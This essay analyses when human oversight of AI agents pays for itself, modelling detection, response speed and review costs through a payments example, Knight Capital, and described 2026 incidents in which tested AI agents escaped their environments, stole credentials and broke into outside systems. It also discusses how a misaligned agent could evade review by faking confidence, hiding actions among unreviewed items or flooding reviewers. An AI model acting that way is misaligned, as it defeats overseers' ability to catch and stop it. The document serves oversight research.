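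Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI causes this kind of decline. When an agent does the work, the person practises less and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it. Repeated approvals are also tiring, so people rely on quick signs, such as whether the code passes its tests. If developers then treat approvals as evidence of good work and use them in training, agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve. That would reduce scrutiny further and make later approvals even less informative.

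Bainbridge described the loss of skill decades earlier. She noted that the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand and still drew on that experience, which later generations wouldn't have. A company that automates its payments this year may have an employee who knows every supplier, but that employee's replacement might never have processed a payment.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation and early studies of generative AI, and offer no new measurements. Many of those studies measure reduced effort or self-reported dependence. There is little direct evidence that months of supervising agents lowers d. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with AI agents and catching hidden defects, but their study of 36 people could easily have missed one.

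Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while the work is under way. That explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it. In the coding study, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and their success rate on hidden defects then rose from 28% to 51%. But real reviewers rarely get such feedback on hidden misalignment; an employee who approves a theft, for example, may not hear about it until the money is gone.

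A small annual loss of skill can make a role that only just pays for itself start to lose money. The payments employee needs a d of at least 12% to cover the $60,000 cost. If d starts at 20% and falls by 15% of its value each year, it is about 12.3% in the fourth year and 10.4% in the fifth, so the role starts to lose money in year five. The 15% is an assumption, but a company could check whether a similar decline was happening.

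Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. They also recommend breaks, regular practice without AI, and moving people between tasks. Bainbridge opposed artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Her concern is weaker if the company later tells the employee which payments it planted, because the employee then knows the agent didn't make those mistakes. Some loss of trust might even be useful if the employee has become too ready to approve payments.

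Planting transfers would also let the company estimate d. If the employee caught 14 of 100 planted transfers, the true rate would probably lie between about 7% and 21%. The company should also count the sound payments the employee froze in the same period, because an employee who knows about the test may object to more payments of every kind. The planted transfers have to resemble the thefts the company is worried about. An employee who catches a payment with an obviously false invoice may still miss a theft in which every invoice looks genuine.

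## The power to act once humans have noticed

In the payments example, an employee who notices the theft saves half the money on average. This fraction is the term a, and it depends on every step that must succeed between noticing a bad transfer and stopping it.

### The parts of a

The employee needs the authority to freeze the account, or a way to reach someone who has it, even at night. They must also be willing to act, although a mistaken freeze will anger suppliers and perhaps their manager. The freeze has to work and take effect before the money is gone. If it comes too late, the bank may still recover some of the transfers.

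*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list of conditions from Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need enough knowledge of the system and of what an intervention will do, the power to change the system's behaviour, control over their own actions, and the right motives. The first condition belongs partly to d and the rest mostly to a. Fatigue can weaken self-control, and poor working conditions can reduce motivation. The paper also treats oversight as a possible target of attack. An AI that is stealing money might disable the freeze button instead of hiding the transfers.

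Let g be the chance that someone has the authority, is willing to use it and has a means that works. Let t be the chance that the stop comes in time, and u the share of the harm that people can undo if it doesn't. If a stop in time prevents all the harm, then

a = g × t + (1 − g × t) × u.

The term g is itself a product. With a 90% chance that someone with authority is available, an 80% chance that this person will act and a 90% chance that the freeze works, g is about 0.65. If t is 50% and the bank can recover nothing, a is about 0.32. That is barely above the 0.3 that the employee needs to cover the $60,000 cost. (The share u should include only money that the company recovers because the employee noticed. If the bank would have reversed some transfers anyway, L is smaller.)

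In the formula, a warning is worth nothing if nobody can act on it. Suppose the company gives the employee a perfect fraud detector, which raises d from 20% to 100%, but removes the freeze button and leaves nobody to call. If the transfers are irreversible, a is zero, and V is 0.02 × 1 × 0 × $50 million − $60,000, or −$60,000. The warning might persuade the company to replace the agent, but that could only prevent later thefts.

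### The race between harm and response

Suppose that, once the employee has noticed, the theft takes one hour on average to complete and the company takes four hours on average to stop it. The simplest model treats both times as exponentially distributed, which means that the chance of finishing in the next minute is always the same, however long the process has been running. The theft then has a rate of 1 per hour and the response a rate of 0.25 per hour. In any short interval, the theft is four times as likely to finish as the response, so the response wins one race in five:

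chance of acting in time = response rate / (response rate + harm rate) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 20%.

The following table shows what various improvements would do for the payments company, assuming that g is 1.

| Change | Chance of acting in time (t) | a | Value of the role (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: harm takes 1 hour, response takes 4 | 20% | 0.20 | −$20,000 |
| Response takes 1 hour | 50% | 0.50 | $40,000 |
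| Response takes 15 minutes | 80% | 0.80 | $100,000 |
| Harm takes 4 hours | 50% | 0.50 | $40,000 |
| Harm takes 24 hours | 86% | 0.86 | $111,000 |
| Half the harm is reversible | 20% | 0.60 | $60,000 |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so slowing the transfers fourfold has the same effect as responding four times as fast. Holding large transfers for a day may be cheaper than keeping someone on call all night. Being able to reverse harm helps most when people respond slowly. Making half the harm reversible adds 0.4 to a when t is 20%, but 0.1 when t is 80%.

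The exponential model favors slow responders. It implies a 22% chance that a response averaging four hours will arrive within the first hour. If the response always takes exactly four hours, perhaps because nobody is on duty until morning, the chance of stopping the theft in time falls below 2%. An agent that can choose when to act would therefore act at night. The model also treats the harm as all or nothing. If the money drained evenly over exactly one hour, a response averaging four hours would save about 12% of it.

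### Knight Capital

The failure at Knight Capital in 2012 shows how little people can save even when they notice a problem almost at once. The fullest official account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), is a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that the firm accepted without admitting or denying the findings. It puts the loss at over $460 million, more than the $440 million that Srivastava and Sah used. If $500 million was at stake, as they estimate, the higher loss lowers the staff's power to act from 0.12 to about 0.08.

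A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the resulting error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began running old code that kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, the firm made four million trades while processing 212 small customer orders.

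Senior staff saw an unusual position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

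Knight's technology staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to find the problem while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then developed the same fault. Such an intervention has a negative a, because it adds to the harm. A realistic estimate of a should average over such mistakes as well as successes.

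The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If it had built up evenly, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have prevented about eight-ninths of it. Staff would have needed only permission to disconnect the system before they understood the fault. A working limit on the account would have been better still, because it would have blocked the orders without anyone having to respond.

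### How long the 2026 incidents ran

The 2026 incidents in which AI models entered outside systems are evidence about *p* and also provide some of the few real timings for *a*.

| Case | When the warning came | Time from warning to stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | A day after agents gained control of an internal server | Staff let the run continue and took the server offline eight days later |
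| OpenAI, 19 July | Eleven days after agents regained internet access | 5 hours 34 minutes until staff began stopping the runs |
| UK AI Security Institute, 28 July | Up to three days after the activity began | Within one hour |
| Anthropic, four incidents | After the runs had ended | Nothing left to stop |

The worst case involved agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability. They escaped from their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two weeks earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the tests and found that agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

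The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems two weeks later, so the people who noticed had time to act, but they didn't think what they saw called for it. Stopping that one run might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI ran many such tests and resumed them on 7 July after repairing the server. But another team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, and the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why this mattered in early July. A warning has to reach someone who has the authority to stop the system and understands why they might need to.

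Time mattered more on 19 July, when the alert came at 12:03 UTC and staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of an underlying machine. They completed their assigned task at 17:34.

OpenAI's timeline also shows that the harm came in stages. On 11 July, the agents posted stolen Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first getting a server to reveal its internal settings. They then took nearly 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to controlling several clusters of machines. A response within an hour would have been too late to protect the first credentials but early enough to prevent much of what followed.

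Much of this happened over a weekend. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to the company's technical timeline. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The UK AI Security Institute reacted much faster, ending every run and isolating the machines within an hour after its security team noticed unusual data transfers. By then, the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days. A warning that late lowers *a*, no matter how quickly people respond.

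Anthropic's models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run. The Mythos 5 session timed out, and an internal research model stopped by itself when it identified its target as real. Anthropic didn't discover the earliest incident, from January, until August. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found signs of trouble in the records. That protected outsiders from further tests but couldn't undo the break-ins. The quickest response came from PyPI's automatic security systems, which removed the malicious package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

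Telling an AI to stop is weaker than cutting off its access. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript, it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps after the reminder. The reminder wasn't a direct order to shut down, which might have worked better. Even so, a company that wants a high g should be able to revoke the agent's credentials without its cooperation.

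### How reliance lowers a

Reliance on an AI can lower *a* even if the AI and the stop button stay the same. The reviewer loses skill, which lowers *d*. In addition, the clerks who once processed payments by hand leave, the old software stops working with the bank's systems, and suppliers come to expect payment within minutes. Each of these last three changes makes a stop more expensive, so people become less willing to order one.

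A freeze is worthwhile if the chance that the theft is real, times the money a freeze would save, exceeds the cost of freezing. Suppose a freeze saves $25 million if the theft is real. While clerks can take over, a freeze costs $5,000, so the employee should freeze the account whenever the chance of theft is above 0.02%. Once the clerks have gone, a freeze stops all payments and costs $1 million, which raises the threshold to 4%. Because nearly all alarms are false, few suspicions will reach that level, so even a sensible employee will let more thefts through than before.

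People may also come to depend on AI to respond to incidents. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. The company switched to a model it could run on its own machines, and now recommends having one ready before an incident. A company that can investigate a suspect AI only with a copy of that AI is in a worse position, because the copy may share the flaw.

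### Handing authority back

Handing off decisions to AI systems raises the same problem for whole institutions. In 2026, people working on AI safety debated whether AI systems that had taken over important decisions in a company or a government might later return them. The systems might do so after finishing a limited job, such as ending an arms race between developers, or after concluding that the handoff had been a mistake, perhaps because people had exaggerated some outside danger. They might also do so if they couldn't go further without becoming more capable and were unsure whether they would then still be trustworthy. Some thought such a return likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

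Most of these reasons apply only to an aligned AI. An AI with hidden misalignment would usually prefer to keep its authority, so a promise to hand it back adds almost nothing to *a*. An AI might know that it was misaligned and still be honest enough to return control, but it would be unwise to count on that. The value of *a* depends mainly on whether people could take authority back from an AI that resisted, and could then use it well.

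Participants in the same debate distinguished letting AI systems make decisions from putting them in a position to do great damage if they chose. A committee might approve every decision and still have an a of zero, if the AI ran the computers and communications that the committee would need to overrule it. Critics replied that such a position is hard to define, since a company's employees could also ruin it if they all decided to, yet few would say that the shareholders had given up control. This objection has some force against treating handoff as a single event, but less against a, which can fall gradually from 0.5 to 0.4 without anyone deciding to hand anything over.

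Keeping the institutions may not be enough either. After a handoff, people might mostly review proposals and give advice. They would practice judging someone else's plans but get little practice at devising options, choosing under pressure and carrying out decisions. If the AI took over the hardest decisions first, people would lose the work they had learned most from. If everything went well, no failure would reveal that they could no longer do the job. This argument is plausible but rests on reasoning, not on measurements of any real handoff.

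Maintaining the ability to act costs money. Suppose the payments company has its staff process payments by hand one day a month, and each of those days costs $3,000 in overtime and delays, or $36,000 a year. If this practice keeps a at 0.5 when it would otherwise fall to 0.2, it prevents an extra $60,000 of expected harm and is worth paying for. If it raised a by only 0.1, it would prevent $20,000 of expected harm, which is less than it costs.

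If the AI is better than people at the work, each day that people practice it also means worse decisions for those affected. Practice can cause accidents too. According to the SEC, Knight Capital ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend in October 2011. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

The case for keeping trained staff is stronger when the stakes are high and the lost ability would take years to rebuild. A company can hire payment clerks within weeks, but a country that had let its air traffic controllers go would need much longer to train new ones. Until they were trained, the country would have to ground most flights if it switched off a suspect AI.

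### Stated policy and tested ability

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, would require the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft is for models developed in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, set out seven rules for companies that use AI models. One is a brake that would let an authorised person stop a model in the middle of a task, according to Constantin's *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) reports that he also said companies shouldn't simply rely on assurances from the firms that make the models.

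The draft code's shutdown rule, like any trained deference, may fail in a model with hidden misalignment. A brake that cuts off computing power or credentials works without the model's cooperation, so it is a better basis for estimating a. But neither statement is evidence of how quickly Microsoft or its customers could stop a model that was doing harm.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting requirement covers only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which the bill's sponsors cited as an example, began in a test, so the requirement might not have covered it.

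Under OpenAI's new rules, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule should raise g because it calls for a pause even when staff are unsure, although OpenAI was still building the tools to halt tests across the company when it published the rule. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but an earlier page helps only if the people who receive it decide differently from the staff who saw the June alert.

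The July incident comes closest to testing how completely OpenAI could stop its agents. Staff began ending the runs on 19 July, but an administrator account that an agent had created survived for another seven hours. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything using that family of research models, but it later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

Companies could measure a before an emergency by holding unannounced drills, including some at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and timing how long it takes to stop every copy of the agent and cancel all its credentials. A perfect record in 20 drills would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The result may also be too optimistic if the agent cooperates, so in some drills the company should instruct a test agent to try to stay online.

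## What human roles cost and how many decisions to review

The payments employee costs the company $60,000 a year. Some costs of a human role fall when the person reviews fewer decisions, while others stay the same. The price of a reviewer's attention tends to rise as the AI gets better.

### The parts of the friction cost

Suppose the agent makes 100,000 payments a year and the employee looks at every one. The $60,000 might divide like this.

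| Part of C | In the example | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 30 seconds per payment at $36 an hour | $30,000 |
| Delay | Late fees and missed discounts averaging 6 cents per payment | $6,000 |
| False alarms | The employee freezes 1% of sound payments | $19,600 |
| Errors people introduce | 44 mistakes at $100 each, such as paying a supplier twice after lifting a freeze | $4,400 |

The expected cost of false alarms is (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × B, where B is the $2 million a year that an aligned agent saves the company. With p at 2%, that is 0.98 × 0.01 × $2 million. The formula assumes frozen payments lose their whole benefit, so it overstates the cost if the employee releases most of them the same day.

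Human review can add errors, which is easy to overlook. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of several hundred professional radiologists. The AI tool on its own did better than about three-quarters of them, yet those who could consult it did no better on average than those who couldn't. They gave the tool's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both often rested on the same information. A clinic that already let the tool decide would probably lose accuracy by giving a typical radiologist the final say, and that loss belongs in C. A person who can only veto the AI's decisions does less damage of this kind than one who can replace them.

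All four costs in the table grow with the number of payments the employee reviews. Other costs are fixed, such as building the review screen, training the employee and keeping someone on call at night. The monthly practice days that would keep the company able to process payments by hand are also a fixed cost, at $36,000 a year. Fixed costs affect whether the company should have the role at all, but not whether the employee should review one more payment.

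### What approval prompts cost programmers

The best measurements of friction come from programmers who use coding agents. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode finish about 25% more code changes. If removing prompts caused all of that increase, approving actions by hand reduces a programmer's output by a fifth, which is $40,000 a year for someone whose work is worth $200,000. The true cost is probably lower, since people who adopt a new mode early may be more productive anyway, and a count of code changes doesn't measure their value.

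*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three sets of code changes by morning. Under manual approval, the agent would have stopped at its first prompt and waited for the engineer to wake up. An approval that takes five seconds of labour can therefore hold up a night's work, so the labour cost alone badly understates the burden of requiring approval.

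Many users respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. The review share in those sessions is zero, whatever the company's policy on human approval. The prompts slow programmers down, but their employer or its customers would bear most of any loss, so programmers have reason to turn off more review than the employer would want.

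Some engineers check an AI agent's work by hand only for selected tasks. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, checks every action when the agent is working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro reads each review of a colleague's code before it goes out. Both decide how much to review based on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Paying people to stay alert

Suppose a company pays reviewers a bonus for every item that turns out right. Careful inspection costs the reviewer 50 cents' worth of effort per item and catches 80% of the AI's errors. It changes the outcome only if the AI was wrong, so a reviewer who cares only about money will inspect an item if

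bonus × AI's error rate × 0.8 ≥ $0.50.

The required bonus per item is $6.25 if the AI gets 10% of items wrong, $62.50 if it gets 1% wrong, and $625 if it gets 0.1% wrong. The company pays this bonus on nearly every item, because nearly every item is right whether or not anyone checked it.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they conclude that a company may rationally choose not to combine people and AI even where the combination would work best. It might instead limit its use of AI, drop the checks and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

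In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version. If pay is proportional to the number of right answers and workers are indifferent to risk, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1 / (the AI's error rate). More sophisticated schemes, including random spot checks and bonuses for a high overall score, may slow this growth but can't stop it as long as pay depends only on whether the final answers are right.

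The company could instead pay the employee a prize for each theft caught. In the payments example, there is a 2% chance of one theft among a year's 100,000 payments, or an average of one theft per five million payments. If the employee has a 20% chance of noticing a theft, the prize would have to be $12.5 million to justify 50 cents of effort on each payment. That would cost the company only $50,000 a year on average, but the employee would win the prize about once in 250 years, and few people would concentrate harder for that.

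Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct. The reward for paying attention depends on how many errors the company plants, so it doesn't vanish as the AI improves. In their simplest example, if full attention costs the worker 50 cents per task, the share of errors the worker catches equals the share of tasks with planted errors times the bonus in dollars. If the company plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays $10 per correction, the worker catches half of all errors, and the bonuses average 25 cents per task however accurate the AI is.

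If the employee can veto payments, the scheme also needs a penalty for freezing legitimate ones, because otherwise the employee could collect every bonus by freezing every payment. The scheme also rewards attention only to the kind of error the company plants, which may not resemble a theft by a misaligned agent.

Vigilance also costs the company less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. If an AI gets 1% of items wrong but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of them, the error rate there is 10%, so the bonus drops from $62.50 to $6.25 and the company pays it on a tenth as many items. Cachon calls knowing when to rely on the AI a separate skill from checking or fixing its output. This helps much less with hidden misalignment, because an AI that is trying to avoid detection has good reason not to fail in predictable places.

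### When a less accurate AI is worth more

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask when an organisation would deliberately hold back its AI's performance. In their model, an organisation chooses among projects whose value is initially unknown. The AI's reliability is the probability that it identifies the best project. An employee can also find a good project by working at it, but may not prefer the same one as the organisation. If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI fails, so the more reliable the AI is, the less the employee works.

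In the simplest version of the model, the employee is as likely to find a project as the AI is to fail. Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the organisation and the employee's favourite is worth 80.

| Reliability of the AI | Chance that the employee finds a project | Average value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 80 |
| 37.5% | 62.5% | 68.75 |
| 75% | 25% | 80 |
| 90% | 10% | 90.8 |

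An AI that is less than 75% reliable leaves the organisation worse off than having no AI. Average results fall as reliability rises to 37.5%, then improve with each further increase, and a nearly perfect AI should make the decisions itself. The initial fall depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the AI. If they work almost as hard whatever it does, a better AI always raises the average.

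Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic AI" for cases where the employee has the final say. The organisation could bias the AI towards choices the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid falling back on them.

Experiments give these models some support. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of a study in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications for mathematical ability. By that account, recruiters with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one. The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a researcher, describes the danger as workers following a good AI without thinking. Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiologist study, says a weaker AI can also help if it is trained on information the person doesn't already see, because its mistakes then overlap less with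 theirs.

At a payments company, raising the employee's detection probability from 20% to 40% would prevent another $100,000 of expected harm a year, which is 5% of the agent's $2 million benefit. Using a worse agent to keep the employee alert would be worthwhile only if it produced that increase while losing less than 5% of the benefit. Planting errors seems a better method, because the company can remove them before any money moves.

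### Which cases to send to people

Reviewing fewer decisions saves money, but how much depends on which decisions people review. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. The best policy in the study let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those cases added almost no benefit.

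AI systems that look equally good need different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence, and answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers used half the cases to choose the cheapest threshold expected to meet an accuracy target with a safety margin, and the other half to check that it met the target.

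Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of the first half of the cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. Chatrath and colleagues calculate the cost per case as the cost of running the agent plus the cost of a review times the share of cases reviewed. At $50 a review, the difference in review costs is $48,000 per 10,000 cases.

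Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would give the right answer 90% of the time; the study included no actual clinician review. They also calculated how accurate reviewers would have to be for a system to meet the target, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. The share of cases that need review at a single target is also a rough measure. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence better predicted whether its answers were right. But Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax in 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold far overshot the target.

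Having humans review the decisions the AI is least confident about works for honest mistakes, but it could be disastrous if the AI is secretly misaligned. An agent that was about to steal money would report that it was certain, so nobody would review the theft. To guard against misalignment, the company should choose which payments to review by features the agent can't easily fake, such as the amount, whether the account is new and whether the bank could reverse the transfer.

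### The best review share

If reviews didn't affect one another, a person should review every decision for which p × d × a × L exceeds the cost of reviewing it. The company would rank decisions from most to least dangerous and work down the list until the next review cost more than it saved.

Attention complicates this, because each extra review leaves the reviewer a little less able to catch problems in all the others. The best review share is therefore the point at which

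harm prevented by the next review − harm missed elsewhere because of it = added cost.

Suppose the riskiest share r of the payments company's payments carries a fraction √r of the expected loss, so the riskiest quarter carries half. Suppose also that the employee's detection probability falls steadily from close to 40% when they review very few payments to 20% when they review all of them. Reviewing every payment costs $60,000, and reviewing fewer costs proportionally less.

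| Review share (r) | Expected loss covered | Detection probability (d) | Harm prevented per year | Cost | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 38% | $60,000 | $6,000 | $54,000 |
| 25% | 50% | 35% | $87,500 | $15,000 | $72,500 |
| 41% | 64% | 32% | $102,000 | $25,000 | $77,000 |
| 67% | 82% | 27% | $109,000 | $40,000 | $69,000 |
| 100% | 100% | 20% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

The role is worth most when people review about 41% of payments. At that point, reviewing another 1,000 payments would prevent about $1,240 of expected harm in those payments, but it would let through about $640 more in the rest and cost $600, so the company would gain nothing. Reviewing every payment is worth about half as much as reviewing 41%, and it prevents slightly less harm than reviewing two-thirds.

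Fixed costs don't change the 41% review share, but they can make the human role not worth keeping. If the company also had to spend more than $77,000 a year on training, software and night cover, reviewing any share of decisions would cost more than it saved.

The table assumes that the company knows which payments are dangerous and that the agent doesn't exploit the ranking. An agent that knew the rule could hide its theft among the 59% of payments nobody reviews, and the company would then spend $25,000 a year for nothing. Picking payments at random would prevent this. Under the same assumptions, the best share to review would then be 70%, and the role would be worth $49,000. A sensible company might review every payment in the riskiest group and a random sample of the others.

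### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the same trade-off for coding agents. Turan labelled 125 test actions by hand as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Simple rules and an AI model give each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold goes to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

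| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through under full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, safety peaks below full review. Turan states that this follows from the assumed fatigue and that no real person took part. The actions were also unusually dangerous, with two-thirds of them needing approval or a block, so the safest review rates, 64% to 72%, are weak evidence about ordinary work.

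The peak doesn't depend on such a steep decline. Suppose the fall in the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, from about 17% to about 5%, came all at once after the fiftieth prompt, and an agent proposes 200 actions in a session. Someone who reviewed all 200 would catch 8% of the dangerous ones on average. If a filter picked out 50 actions that included three-quarters of the dangerous ones, someone who reviewed only those 50 would catch nearly 13% of all the dangerous actions. The filter would have to include just under half of the dangerous actions to match full review.

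This kind of fatigue harms only later reviews. If the reviewer could see the riskiest items first, extra reviews at the end of the day would take time but wouldn't cause the reviewer to miss more problems. The payments employee could sort each morning's queue by risk, but a programmer can't do the same with a coding agent's prompts because the agent needs an answer to each one before it moves on.

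An attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sends 88% of routine actions for review lets through 40% of malicious actions if the attacker adds 50 routine ones first. A guard that sends only 26% lets none through until the attacker has added about 100 routine actions, but with 250 it does as badly as the first guard. A misaligned agent that controls its own stream of requests could do the same.

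### Rivals that do without reviewers

The table of costs left out the disadvantage a careful company has against its competitors. If slower payments drive away one supplier whose discounts were worth $50,000 a year, the employee's value falls from $40,000 to −$10,000.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this pressure on a larger scale in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023). He argued that companies run by AI could operate much faster than those run by people, and that AI workers would be easier to manage because they don't need the same motivation or pay. The same might apply to armies and governments. He proposed that AI systems ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The AI would have to explain the pros and cons, teach the person any background they needed and perhaps quiz them before accepting an "okay".

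A quiz would probably raise d a great deal, but it would also add labour and delay. Schulman expected heavy pressure to drop the requirement because it slows things down. He thought its most serious flaw was that regulators might protect jobs that no longer needed people. His example was New York's subway conductors, whose union had lobbied to keep them.

A common rule can remove only one part of C, the business a company loses to competitors. If every company has to employ a reviewer, none loses customers for it, although all still pay for labour and false alarms. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Schulman said that such a rule would need the agreement of every country or of all the companies that supply the models. He also questioned whether firms run by AI would be better. They might do better most of the time but still carry a higher risk of a very large failure.

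He suggested that liability could change the incentives. If half of the $50 million loss would fall on outsiders, the employee would save the company only $50,000 a year in expected harm but cost it $60,000. The company would cut the role, even though keeping it would have a net benefit of $40,000 a year when outsiders are included. If the company had to pay for the whole loss, it would keep the role.

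### When waiting for people raises the total risk

So far, the cost of a human role has been money, which a large enough potential loss could always outweigh. The problem is harder in Ryan Greenblatt's case for deferring to AI systems, where keeping humans in their roles can itself raise the chance of catastrophe. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* defines deferring as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Outside risks include a rival's misaligned AI, a hostile state and terrorists with biological weapons. These dangers continue while people check what the AIs have done.

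Let the outside risk be the probability of a catastrophe from such a source, and suppose it would be as bad as a takeover by the company's own AI. If both probabilities are small enough to add, human checks lower total risk only if p × d × a is greater than the outside risk they add. The break-even probability becomes

(outside risk with human checks − outside risk without them) / (d × a).

L cancels because the same loss is at stake on both sides, so the size of that loss can't justify the human role here. Suppose checks raise the outside risk from 4% to 10%. If people would catch and stop three in five misaligned systems, the checks are worthwhile only if p is above 10%. If people would stop one in ten, p would have to be above 60%.

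A 2026 diagram of Greenblatt's argument quantifies the delay for a well-meaning AI company with a lead of one to 12 months. A rival might be three months from an AI that rapidly improves itself, and preparing for that might take 25 to 125 years of work at the human pace, much of it philosophical and hard to check. The company would therefore have to work 100 to 500 times faster than people do. The diagram's guesses are that AIs could think 50 times faster than people, that using 100,000 of them instead of 1,000 researchers would multiply the speed by another 10 to 20, and that working around the clock would triple it. Together, these would make the work at least 1,500 times faster.

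The author expects perhaps a tenfold speed-up if people check the work, because understanding the research well enough to catch a schemer is roughly as hard as doing it. Three months at ten times the human pace yields two and a half years of work, a tenth of the 25 years that the company needs by the lowest estimate. The argument depends mostly on that estimate. If the company needed only two years of work, people could check all of it in time.

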